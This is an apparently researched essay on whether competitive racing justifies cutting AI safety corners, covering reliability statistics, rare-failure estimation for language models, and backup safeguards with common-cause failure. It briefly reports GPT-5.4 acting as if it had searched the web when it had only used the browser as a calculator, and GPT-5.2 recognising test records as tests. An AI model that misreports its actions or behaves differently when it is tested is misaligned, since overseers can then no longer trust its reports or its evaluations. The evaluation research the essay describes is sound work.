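# Whether competition justifies cutting corners on AI safety engineering

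## The argument for cutting corners

Companies that build advanced AI compete for customers, investors and skilled staff, and their governments compete for economic and military advantage. Safety work takes time, which a rival can use to catch up. Researchers, company executives and officials disagree about whether this pressure ever justifies doing less safety work.

Suppose a company has trained a new model that has passed every test so far. The safety team wants three more months to look for rare and serious failures, but a competitor is close behind, and the company may lose its lead if it waits. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, says in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that leading American AI companies are seldom more than a few months apart, and seldom more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.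 The extra tests could therefore use up the company's whole lead over an American competitor, and between a quarter and a half of its lead over a Chinese one.

### Terms

A *safeguard* is a measure that a developer adds to a system to catch its failures or limit their harm, such as a monitor, an audit or a shutdown rule. A rule that a person must approve the model's riskier actions would also be a safeguard. *Verification* is testing, analysis or proof that raises justified confidence that a system behaves as it should, and would include the three months of tests.

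*Cutting a corner* means dropping or weakening a safety measure to save time or money, in a way that raises expected harm (the chance of each harm times its size). *Substitution*, which can look identical on a project schedule, means replacing a safety measure with a cheaper one without raising expected harm.

Suppose a company's AI agent tidies up customers' files and deletes the wrong folder in one task out of 10,000. Another month of testing would probably reduce that to one in 50,000. The company skips the extra testing and keeps backup copies instead, which restore the lost files 19 times out of 20. Customers then permanently lose files in about one task out of 200,000. Substituting backups for testing leaves them safer than the extra month of testing probably would have.

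Now suppose the agent pays invoices and sends money to the wrong account once in 10,000 tasks. The company skips the same month of testing and again relies on its backups. But restoring a backup of the accounts doesn't recover the money, so the company still loses money once in 10,000 tasks, when testing would have reduced that to once in 50,000. The company has cut a corner, though it may well believe it has made a substitution, because telling the two apart requires estimating risk, and people in a hurry can get such estimates wrong.

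A *race* is competition in which arriving earlier than rivals brings a large part of the reward. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, use almost the same definition and explain where the reward might come from. The first company can patent its inventions or keep them secret, win customers who later find it costly to switch, and secure scarce hardware, data and researchers. They add that this advantage may not exist, because a latecomer can build on the leader's research, learn from the leader's customers and wait until regulations are clearer. A race need not end, since companies may compete indefinitely to stay ahead.

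Many companies can therefore be hurrying without being in a race. The research group AI Impacts stresses this distinction because people who say they must win use the race to excuse serious harm to others and to give up on coordination. Both excuses are valid only if the incentives themselves reward speed.

A *lead* is the time by which one developer is ahead of the next. A developer with a long lead can spend some of it on safety, and Askell and colleagues note that a front-runner has less incentive to trade safety for speed when the gap is larger. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, Anthropic promises to delay if it has or is about to have a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The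 promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, although the company says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too.

### The argument from a rival

The usual case for releasing early rests on the fear that somebody worse will get there first. A 2023 essay in Time described the worry that if a safer lab pauses, a more reckless one may end up controlling the future. Anthropic similarly says that if one developer stopped to put safety measures in place while others went on without them, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen.

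To get from that fear to a decision to skip the three months of tests takes six premises:

1. The rival will build the system anyway.
2. The rival is less careful than the developer, or has worse aims.
3. The saved time materially raises the developer's chance of arriving first.
4. Arriving first lets the winner reduce the danger.
5. The risk that the cut corner adds is smaller than the risk that it avoids.
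6. The developer has no safer way to keep its lead.

Proponents accept that cutting corners makes the developer's own system more dangerous. They claim that it still reduces the total danger, counting what the rival would otherwise have done.

The argument depends on the word "anyway" in the first premise, which implies that the rival will build its system regardless of what the developer does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, examine the view that a country, usually the United States, should hurry to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that at least matches the most competent people at every kind of mental work. They accept that racing may be reasonable against an opponent who is certain to race. But they find such certainty implausible, and they argue that one side's racing makes the other more likely to race. Amodei (2026), in *We Must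 Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, makes a similar concession about companies, writing that being ahead "also accelerates the field". If the developer's haste is part of what drives the rival, the developer cannot treat the rival's system as fixed.

The second premise combines two fears. The first is that a careless rival will build AI first. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* summarizes an objection by the blogger Scott Alexander, who worried that criticism of AI companies would mostly discourage the most careful of them and that "the reckless ones will get there first". The second fear is that a rival with bad aims will build it first. Amodei writes that authoritarian states must not do so, and that concern would apply even if their engineers were scrupulous. Evidence for one fear does little to support the other, since a rival's poor test results don't reveal its aims and a hostile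 government may test its systems very thoroughly.

For the third premise, saved time matters only if it might change who arrives first. Skipping three months of tests could decide the order if a competitor is two weeks behind, but it would make almost no difference if the competitor is two years behind.

President Donald Trump stated the fourth premise in September 2026, when he argued against slowing down. "Whoever wins AI wins," he told reporters, and he said that winning would help address the risks (Associated Press, *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI*, 2026). Many who share this view expect the winner to gain what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, enough superiority to dominate the world completely. Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models an extreme case in which the runner-up gets almost nothing, so each side prefers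 even a slim chance of controlling an AGI built in a hurry to coming second. Tan regards this as a trap and looks for ways out, such as making developers liable for harm or having the winner share the prize.

For the premise to hold, the prize must be large and the winner must be able to use its position to make the world safer, for example by stopping the rival's carelessly built system or defending people against it. If the rival still releases that system three months later, the world faces the danger the developer wanted to prevent as well as the risk the developer added by cutting corners.

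The fifth premise is a matter of arithmetic. Let *p* be the chance that the developer arrives first, *s* the chance that its system is then safe, and *r* the chance that the rival's system is safe if the rival arrives first. If the two have equally good aims, and whoever arrives first settles the outcome, the chance that things go well is

*p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *r*

This is a simple case of a formula in *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, a forum post from 2018. In an invented example, the two companies are equally likely to win if the developer tests fully (*p* = 0.5). The developer's system then has a 90% chance of being safe and the rival's has a 60% chance, so the overall chance of a good outcome is 75%. Skipping the tests raises *p* to 0.6. The overall chance rises to about 77% if the developer's system is still 88% likely to be safe, but falls to 72% if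 it is only 80% likely to be safe. The argument for skipping the tests therefore succeeds only if the untested system is more than 85% likely to be safe.

The result reverses when the rival is careful. If the rival's system is 95% likely to be safe, raising *p* to 0.6 lowers the total from 92.5% to 92%, even when skipping the tests does no damage, because the less safe system is now more likely to come first. According to the post, a small shift of effort from safety to speed is worthwhile only if the proportional loss of safety, divided by the proportional gain in the chance of winning, is smaller than the share of expected value that the developer would lose if the rival won.

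In practice, the developer has to guess all these numbers, and it knows least about the rival's. If the rival seems frightening enough, almost any risk can look acceptable. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a ten percent or higher risk of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed unacceptable. Askell and colleagues describe the possibility that a company releases a system it thinks is worse than no system at all because it expects the rival's to be worse still.

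That leaves the sixth premise. The developer might hire more testers and finish in six weeks, or release the system first to a few customers under close watch. It might also agree with its rival that both will test. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that cooperation between governments, perhaps with carefully designed deterrence, would be much less risky than racing and would bring most of the benefits people expect from it. If any of these options would protect the lead well enough, the argument gives no reason to drop the tests.

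It also matters whose risk the developer is counting. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish the claim that racing serves a country's own interest from the claim that the country morally ought to race, which requires its victory to be much better for the world. The same distinction applies to companies. If a company would lose a lot of money by coming second but the public would lose nothing, the premises might show that haste is profitable without showing that it is justified.

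### Two arguments that need no rival

People often defend a shorter testing period with reasons unrelated to competition, which even a monopolist could give.

One of them is about cost. Once tests have found the common failures, finding the rare ones may take much more time. A second safeguard, even an imperfect one, might catch many of them for much less money. The file-tidying agent with its backups is an example. If this reasoning is right in a given case, the developer has substituted a second safeguard for further testing and hasn't cut a corner.

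The other argument is that engineers may learn more about a working system's failures from a quick experiment than from months of preparation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report a large-scale version of this argument from supporters of racing, who say that research on alignment (getting AI systems to act as their designers or users intend) may depend on having more capable systems. Results from weak systems may not carry over to strong ones, and strong systems may themselves help with the research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much from the weak models of that time about the dangers he had in mind. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and offers this as a reason to slow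 down now and study them. So the fact that engineers can learn a lot from working systems doesn't settle how fast to build the next one. It also doesn't settle whether to release one, since engineers can run many experiments before any customer uses the system.

The argument that competition from a rival justifies cutting corners needs different evidence from these arguments, but it is easily confused with them. A company may show that a monitor catches most failures and then speak as if it had shown that competition excuses the rest. The following sections discuss the claims separately.

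| Claim | Section that tests it |
|---|---|
| More verification brings less and less safety for its cost | Why each further gain in proven reliability costs more |
| An imperfect safeguard can cost less than more verification | When a second, imperfect safeguard beats more verification |
| Quick experiments can teach more than careful preparation | What fast experiments teach, and what they cannot |
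| Saved time raises the chance of arriving first, at a smaller risk than it avoids (premises 3 and 5) | How rivalry lowers the safety a developer chooses |
| The rival will build the system anyway, and no safer way to keep the lead exists (premises 1 and 6) | What slowing down achieves, alone and together |
| The rival is less careful, and the winner will use its position to reduce the danger (premises 2 and 4) | What AI developers have done under competitive pressure |
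| All six premises together make it right to cut a corner | Whether a rival's carelessness justifies one's own |

### The Asilomar principle

The classic statement of the opposing view is the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), a list of 23 principles that was produced at a conference at Asilomar in California and has 5,720 signatures. Under the principle titled "Race Avoidance", teams that build AI should "actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards", with no exception for what is feasible. The next principle is that AI systems should be safe and secure throughout their working lives, "and verifiably so where applicable and feasible". People can disagree about how much verification is feasible, which leaves room for the argument about cost.

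*Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?* (Conn, 2017) quotes the Harvard psychologist Joshua Greene, who called cutting corners on safety "an act of selfishness". In his view, a developer who does this puts everyone at greater risk for private gain, and would have no reason to do so unless it expected most of the benefits for itself. The six premises are meant to supply a different reason, that the public is better off if the more careful developer arrives first. Greene's charge applies to a developer that cuts corners and cannot show that those premises hold.

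The principle is that teams should cooperate, but it doesn't cover what one team should do when the others refuse. Conn also quotes Elon Musk, who said that companies "kind of have to race" because a competitor will crush any that don't. Susan Craw, an AI professor, supported the principle but thought it would be hard to police unless people accepted it. She said that whether cooperation works "will really depend on who's in this space with you".

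## Why each further gain in proven reliability costs more

The Asilomar principles call for AI systems to be verifiably safe only where that is feasible. Feasibility is a real limit because a system can be more reliable than its developer is able to show. Even if an AI agent fails only once in a million tasks, a developer that has watched it complete 300 tasks without a failure can conclude only that it probably fails less than once in a hundred. An agent that fails once in a thousand tasks would probably have passed the same test.

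### The 3/p rule

Suppose a system fails with the same probability *p* every time someone uses it, and one use doesn't affect the next. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without failing is then (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is at most *p*, a tester needs enough trials that a system failing with probability *p* would get through them all only 5% of the time:

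(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*.

| Claim: the system fails at most | Failure-free trials needed | Extra trials compared with the row above | Expected failures in 10,000 uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 time in 10 | 29 | – | 1,000 |
| 1 time in 100 | 299 | 270 | 100 |
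| 1 time in 1,000 | 2,995 | 2,696 | 10 |
| 1 time in 10,000 | 29,956 | 26,961 | 1 |

Moving from the first row to the second takes 270 more trials and rules out 900 failures, while moving from the third to the fourth takes almost 27,000 more trials and rules out nine. Each step down the table takes about ten times as many additional trials as the step before and rules out a tenth as many failures, so the number of trials needed to rule out one failure rises about a hundredfold with each step.

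If an extra month of testing cut wrong deletions by the file-tidying agent from the previous section to one in 50,000 tasks, proving it would take about 150,000 trials with no wrong deletions. A single wrong deletion would raise the total needed from 3/*p* to about 4.7/*p*, or roughly 237,000 trials.

A system also has to be much more reliable than the claim being tested to have a good chance of passing. One that fails on average once in 10,000 uses has only a 5% chance of completing the 29,956 trials in the last row without a failure, while one that fails once in 100,000 has a 74% chance.

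Engineers disagree about whether to trust such counts. In *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, Daniels and Tudor (2022) reproduce a table from IEC 61508, an international safety standard. The table follows the 3/*p* rule, listing 300,000 failure-free uses for a claimed failure probability of 1 in 100,000. They think the rule overstates reliability because software may not have the same probability of failure on every use. A program with a counter that overflows after 65,535 uses will pass 65,535 trials and fail the next one. A program that mishandles 29 February could have run for 35,040 hours from March 2016 before anyone noticed. They add that testers must restart the count after any change to the software unless they can justify keeping the old results.

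These are good objections, but they imply that a developer who relies only on trials needs at least 3/*p* of them, and possibly many more.

A system's reliability also tends to get harder to improve as it rises. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) applies software reliability theory to language models. It cites a study of nine large IBM software products in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Fixing 100 of those faults prevents one failure every 50 years, a tenth as many as fixing a single fault that causes a failure every five years. Testers usually find the frequent faults first, so later repairs tend to prevent fewer failures.

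Zhao therefore distinguishes testing that looks for faults from testing that estimates how often users will encounter them. Testers looking for faults choose difficult cases, and a long list of fixed bugs doesn't show how often the remaining ones will cause problems.

### A million years of testing

The required number of trials becomes absurd for systems on which lives depend. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper from NASA's Langley Research Center, divided systems into three bands:

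- low reliability, with more than one failure per 1,000 hours
- moderate reliability, between one failure per 1,000 hours and one per 10 million hours
- ultrareliability, with less than one failure per 10 million hours

Software that controls aircraft or nuclear reactors has to be in the last band. Butler and Finelli give the example of a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system runs for ten billion hours on average before it fails, so a tester running one unit should expect to wait 1,141,550 years for a failure. With ten units the wait is 114,155 years, and with 10,000 units it is 114 years. Butler and Finelli note that such systems are usually too expensive to test more than ten units. They also consider a single failure far too little evidence for a good estimate. The 3/*p* rule would require about three times as much testing, or 30 billion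 hours, without a failure.

Some researchers hoped to shorten the wait by extrapolating. Programmers test a program until it fails, repair the bug and test again, recording how rare failures become. A *reliability growth model* fits a curve to these records and predicts the failure rate after the latest repair, without further testing. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from six programs. In one, called A1, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to about 0.0008 as programmers removed six bugs. The fitted curve implied that each repair cut the probability to about a quarter of its previous value.

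If A1 had to handle ten inputs a second and meet the one-in-a-billion target, it could fail on only about three in a million billion inputs. According to the curve, reaching that rate would take 23 repairs. But the 23rd bug would cause a failure so rarely that finding it alone would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. These figures assume that a curve fitted to frequent failures still holds for extremely rare ones, which nobody could check.

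Faster testing sometimes helps. In Butler and Finelli's example, if each input takes a tenth of a second to test, the expected testing time falls to 1.32 years when the system receives one input a day and to 16 days when it receives one a month. They doubted that this would help with real-time systems, because slower systems usually do more computing for each input and someone still has to check every answer.

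### What a proof adds

A *formal proof* is a mathematical demonstration that a program's code meets a precisely stated requirement for every possible input, so engineers don't need to sample. This is valuable because, as Bertolino and Strigini (1998) explain in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, a program with a 90% chance of containing no dangerous fault has at least a 90% chance of never failing dangerously, however often people use it.

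Trials can't assure us that a system will never fail in service. Bertolino and Strigini consider a critical system on 400 airliners that together make about 3.6 million flights over 30 years. Even if testers had somehow shown that the system fails on only one flight in 10 million, there could still be a 30% chance of at least one failure in that time.

A proof covers only the requirements that the engineers wrote down. Butler and Finelli describe software as correct or incorrect only "with respect to its specification". Suppose engineers prove that the file-tidying agent never deletes a file that the customer has opened in the past year. The agent may still delete tax records that the customer hasn't opened in that time, and the proof will be correct. Bertolino and Strigini add that a proof about code doesn't guarantee that the physical computer running it will do what its users need.

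They find claims of perfection plausible mainly when the program is very simple or the claim is narrow, such as that two parts of a program can never get stuck waiting for each other. Even then, an assessor needs to know how often similar proofs have missed a defect, and in 1998 nobody was collecting those statistics.

Engineers might prove that a separate permission check never lets an AI agent make payments above a fixed limit. But to prove that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, they would first need a formal definition of harmful advice, and probably no one could write one.

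### Testing AI systems

AI developers can test much faster than the builders of flight software because they can run thousands of copies of a model at once. A test of 300,000 short conversations is feasible. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that OpenAI has tried. The researchers take real conversations with an older model, remove identifying details and let the new model write the next reply. They count the replies that show misbehavior, use this as a forecast, and compare it with the model's behavior after release.

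For one model, GPT-5.4, an audit of about 700,000 replies after release was calculated to reveal any new type of misbehavior that occurred in more than about 0.003% of replies, or 1 in 35,000. The 3/*p* rule would give a limit of about 1 in 230,000 for the same number of failure-free trials. The audit's limit is weaker because it assumes reviewers notice a new problem only after ten occurrences and allows for up to ten unknown types of misbehavior at once.

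Williams and colleagues warn that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. The chance is roughly 10%, yet the failure would happen about 100 times in every billion conversations. People send language models billions of queries every day, according to *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026).

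Small tests can be very misleading. Angell and colleagues gave five models 313 harmful requests, without any tricks to get around their safety training. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when it answered each one 10,000 times.

Measuring a low failure rate takes even more trials than ruling out a high one. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) calculates that estimating a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 to within about 10% takes around 10 million runs. After a million runs without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as 0.00053%, or about 1 in 190,000, at the stricter confidence level the paper uses.

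### Getting more from each trial

Several groups have found ways to reduce these numbers. Kim and colleagues generated about 100,000 versions of each of several school mathematics problems by changing the names and numbers, and noticed that failures clustered. In one problem about colored balls, 82% of the failures of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b model occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. The researchers therefore sampled more often from inputs that tended to cause failures, then corrected for the uneven sampling. In the best case, this required 156 times fewer runs than ordinary sampling. Most reductions were much smaller, often between two and ten times, and the method made almost no difference where failures were spread out.

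Angell and colleagues change the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, and then give each of those answers less weight. If the altered model is 100 times as likely as the original to produce a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as one hundredth of a failure. They could estimate a failure probability of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers, and generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than with ordinary counting.

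Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, show why a developer might need a method for estimating rare failure rates. They trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to write code that compares secret tokens without leaking information through its running time. When they ran the model 2,000 times each before and after this training, they typically saw no failures, so they couldn't tell whether the training had helped. Measuring the failure rate by counting failures directly took a few hundred thousand runs.

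Their method reverses the effect of the training until failures are common, measures the failure rate there, and uses it to estimate the trained model's rate. It needed about 1,000 checked runs to estimate rates as low as 1 in 100,000, far fewer than direct measurement would need, plus a preliminary scan that took little compute. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate. But the method needs access to the model's internal probabilities both before and after training, and it estimates the rate only of failures people have already thought of, on prompts they have already chosen.

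Another approach extrapolates from the most dangerous queries in a small test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how likely each query is to produce a bad answer, fit a line to the ten highest results and extend it to a larger number of queries. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. The method works only if the test queries resemble those users will send. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, a 2026 paper, finds that the method usually predicts too much risk, which is the safer mistake, but can predict too little when the test misses a rare type of failure.

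Making a model less safe to estimate how often it fails has a similar weakness. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a thirtyfold reduction in test runs from mixing a model with a less safe version of itself. A commenter imagines a case where the less safe version calls people "numbskulls", while the original sometimes calls them "buffoons". Mixing the two makes "numbskull" more common but not "buffoon", so the extrapolation would miss the insult that users actually receive and put the chance of an insult at one in a million.

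These methods reduce the work needed to measure known failures, sometimes greatly, and they partly answer Butler and Finelli's pessimism. They do less to address the pair's warning that a pattern observed among frequent failures may not continue among rare ones.

### When the trials don't match real use

The 3/*p* rule also assumes that the trials resemble real use, which is hard to arrange for a system that accepts almost any text. Angell and colleagues found that harmless-looking changes to the wording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Zhao argues that reliability depends on the user as well as the model, since two people may ask for very different things. Zhao also points out that 2,000 related replies may contain much less information than 2,000 independent trials, and that the people or models judging the replies make mistakes.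 If those mistakes are biased in one direction, running more trials won't correct them.

Running many copies in parallel is only a partial solution. Daniels and Tudor observe that a million copies running for an hour each give no assurance that one copy will run properly for two hours, which matters for AI agents that work for days.

A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to decide whether records of its own behavior came from tests or from ordinary use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the records from traditional tests as tests, and 5.38% of those from real conversations. Their simulated conversations looked much more like real ones, which is a strong reason to use them.

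The simulation still produced some large errors. GPT-5.4 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for information. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The researchers attribute most of the error to differences between their simulation and the real system, which they may be able to fix.

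Frequent updates shorten the time any result stays valid. The study covers four models that OpenAI had in use between August 2025 and March 2026, and a single model's rate of misbehavior often varied considerably while it was in service. Zhao would require a new assessment after important changes to the model, its instructions, its filters or the way people use it. A developer may be able to reuse some evidence from one version for the next, but must explain why it still applies.

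### Where to stop

Because each further gain takes more testing, a developer will eventually do better to spend its next month on something other than more trials of the same kind. The timing depends on how often people will use the system and how much harm a failure would do.

Bertolino and Strigini give an example at each extreme. A shutdown system in a nuclear plant might have to act 60 times in 30 years. If it fails one time in 1,000, it has a 94% chance of never failing in that period, and about 3,000 trials are enough to support a claim of that failure rate. A critical system in a million cars might have to work on 3 billion trips. Even if it fails only once in a billion trips, it has a 95% chance of failing at least once.

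A rough calculation shows how the stakes affect the stopping point. Let each trial cost *c*, let customers use the system *N* times and let each failure do harm worth *H*. After *n* trials without a failure, the developer can't rule out a failure probability of about 3/*n*. If it cautiously budgets for that rate, its total cost is

*c* × *n* + 3 × *N* × *H* / *n*

which is lowest when *n* = √(3*NH*/*c*). If a trial costs $1, customers will use the system a million times and each failure costs $100, the developer should stop after about 17,000 trials. If each failure costs $10,000, it should continue to about 170,000. This leaves out the chance that a trial will reveal a fault worth fixing, which is a reason to test more.

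A company with a close rival loses more by delaying, which raises *c*. This is the legitimate part of the argument for stopping earlier. But a company that leaves harm to other people out of *H* will stop too early even if its arithmetic is correct.

A developer that has barely begun testing cannot appeal to diminishing returns, because the first few hundred trials are by far the most informative. Bertolino and Strigini mention that the Space Shuttle's software, as first delivered, had a fault with a more than 1 in 100 chance of causing an error at startup. About 300 realistic trials would have had a 95% chance of exposing it.

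For the most dangerous failures, no practical number of trials may be enough to prove that a system is reliable enough. Butler and Finelli thought this left engineers with two unappealing options: accept a lower standard of reliability or stop trying to measure it by experiment. A developer can sometimes limit the number of uses instead. If it has shown that an agent fails at most once in 10,000 tasks and lets customers use it for only 1,000, the chance of any failure is at most about 10%. If it releases the same agent for a million tasks, it should be prepared for as many as 100 failures.

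## When a second, imperfect safeguard beats more verification

Once further trials add little evidence, a developer can spend the next month building a safeguard instead. How much that helps depends on how often the safeguard works when the main system has failed.

### The product rule

Harm gets through only if the main system fails and the safeguard then misses the failure. The risk from the two together is therefore

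P(main system fails) × P(safeguard misses, given that the main system has failed)

The second factor can differ greatly from the safeguard's overall error rate. If an AI agent fails once in 1,000 tasks, a monitor that approves everything is right 99.9% of the time but catches none of the failures.

The factors multiply, so halving either one halves the risk. The developer should therefore spend the month on whichever it can cut by the larger proportion. Suppose tests have shown that the main system fails at most once in 1,000 uses, and the developer wants to reach 1 in 10,000. By the 3/*p* rule, testing alone would take about 27,000 more trials without a failure. Adding a safeguard that misses at most one failure in ten would also reach the target, since 1/1,000 × 1/10 = 1/10,000. The developer can show that the safeguard is this reliable with 29 trials, provided it catches the failure in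 every one.

Those trials need 29 failures, and a system that fails once in 1,000 uses takes about 29,000 uses to produce them. Waiting for real failures would use up the whole saving, so testers have to stage failures, for example by putting a wrong account number into a payment and seeing whether the safeguard stops it. Staged failures are easy to produce, but the result holds only if they resemble the real ones.

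Combining the two results also lowers confidence. Each limit holds with 95% confidence, and the two 5% chances of being wrong can add up, so the guaranteed confidence that both hold is only 90%. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, sum this up as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". A developer that wants 95% overall could test each part to 97.5%, which takes 3,688 clean trials of the main system and 36 of the safeguard. That is still about an eighth of the 29,956 trials needed without the safeguard.

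An assessor's remaining doubt about two safeguards can matter more than the failure probabilities claimed for them. *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) considers an assessor who is 95% sure that one safeguard's failure probability is below 1 in 100,000 and 95% sure that the other's is below 1 in 100. Multiplying these bounds gives 1 in 10 million. But if the assessor can say nothing about the remaining 5%, the expected failure probability could be as high as about 5%, because the system might fail every time if that doubt is justified. Even rough worst-case limits lower this bound greatly. If the assessor is also certain that the two probabilities are no worse than 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10, the bound drops to 1 in 100,000.

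Now suppose the safeguard caught all 29 staged failures but misses half of the real ones. The system then causes harm 5 times in 10,000 uses, five times the target. A safeguard with a 50% chance of missing each staged failure would have had about a 1 in 537 million chance of catching all 29, so the staged failures were almost certainly easier to catch than the real ones.

### Testing the main system less

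So far the developer has kept all its earlier tests and added a safeguard. A developer in a hurry may instead use the safeguard to justify fewer tests of the main system. If a trial of either part costs the same, the cheapest way to claim a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 is to test each part to 1 in 100.

| Plan | Main system shown to fail at most | Safeguard shown to miss at most | Clean trials in total | Claimed harm per 10,000 uses | Harm per 10,000 uses if the safeguard misses half |
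|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test the main system only | 1 in 10,000 | – | 29,956 | 1 | 1 |
| Add a safeguard to a well-tested system | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 3,024 | 1 | 5 |
| Test both parts lightly | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 598 | 1 | 50 |

On paper, the three plans are equally safe, and the last costs a fiftieth as much as the first. But the cheaper the plan, the more its safety depends on the safeguard, and the worse the outcome if the safeguard works less well than expected.

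If the developer lets the main system's failure probability rise tenfold, this counts as substitution only if the safeguard misses no more than one real failure in ten. If it misses more, expected harm rises and the developer has cut a corner. The file-tidying agent from the first section meets this condition. Without the extra month of tests, it failed five times as often, so its backups could miss up to one lost file in five without raising expected harm. They missed only one in 20.

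Whether the safeguard reduces risk also depends on what the company would have done without it. If the company had already decided to release at 1 in 1,000, adding a safeguard that misses half of the failures halves the risk. But if it had planned the 27,000 trials and cancels them because of the safeguard, its customers are five times as likely to suffer harm as they would have been with the trials alone.

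### When two protections fail together

A safeguard that shares a weakness with the main system can have a good record and still miss most of the failures it is meant to catch. Engineers call this common-cause failure. The best-known evidence comes from an experiment on *N-version programming*, in which several teams write the same program separately and the computer takes a majority vote. This method should be very reliable if the programs fail independently, so that one program's failure on an input makes another's no more or less likely.

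*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a test of that assumption. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more inputs and compared the results with those of a program they trusted.

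Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times. Given each program's failure rate, independent failures would have produced about 126 such cases. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

A low failure rate doesn't guarantee that a version will be a good backup. Version 3 failed on only 0.23% of all inputs, but it would have been a poor backup for version 25 because it failed on 94 of the 97 inputs where version 25 failed. It would have been a perfect backup for version 24, which failed on 260 inputs, because the two never failed on the same input. So a claim that a safeguard is independent needs to specify what it is independent of.

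Many of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which isn't true when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one programmer forgot one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. About half of all the faults involved at least two programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are hard for everybody, or that ordinary testing removes the unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones. If the second explanation is right, testing a program well makes its remaining failures more likely to be shared by a similar program.

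The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson say they targeted a single aspect of the method, the statistical independence of failures. They didn't conclude that the method never works.

AI coding agents show the same pattern. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave agents the original specification and got 48 programs that passed the 200 tests, written in three programming languages with models from several companies. In a million further tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, against about 115 expected. Many programs had the same geometrical mistake, using the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

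Voting still helped a good deal. A single program failed 387 times on average, and a group of three failed 131 times, a reduction of about two thirds. If the failures had been independent, the average group would have failed less than once. A developer that estimated the remaining risk by multiplying the programs' failure rates would therefore have underestimated it more than a hundredfold.

The usual explanation is that difficulty varies. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, states it as a formula, following work by Eckhardt and Lee from 1985. If a main system fails on average with probability *a* and a checker misses flaws on average with probability *b*, the chance that a flaw gets past both is

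*a* × *b* + covariance

where the covariance is positive if the cases that are hard for one tend to be hard for the other.

This can produce the disappointment in the worked example. Suppose one task in 100 is hard, and an agent fails on one in ten hard tasks but never on ordinary ones. It then fails once in 1,000 tasks. Its safeguard misses one failure in 100 on ordinary tasks and half of the failures on hard tasks. If testers stage their 29 failures in ordinary tasks, the safeguard has a 75% chance of catching them all. But every real failure happens in a hard task, so the safeguard misses half of them.

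Ghanem proposes testing for independence directly by dividing the rate at which the checker misses the main system's own flaws by the rate at which it misses flaws that someone else planted. A ratio of 1 indicates independence. In the example, the ratio would be 50. A developer has to collect some of the system's own failures for this test, but can start with those found in earlier testing.

### Safeguards made of AI

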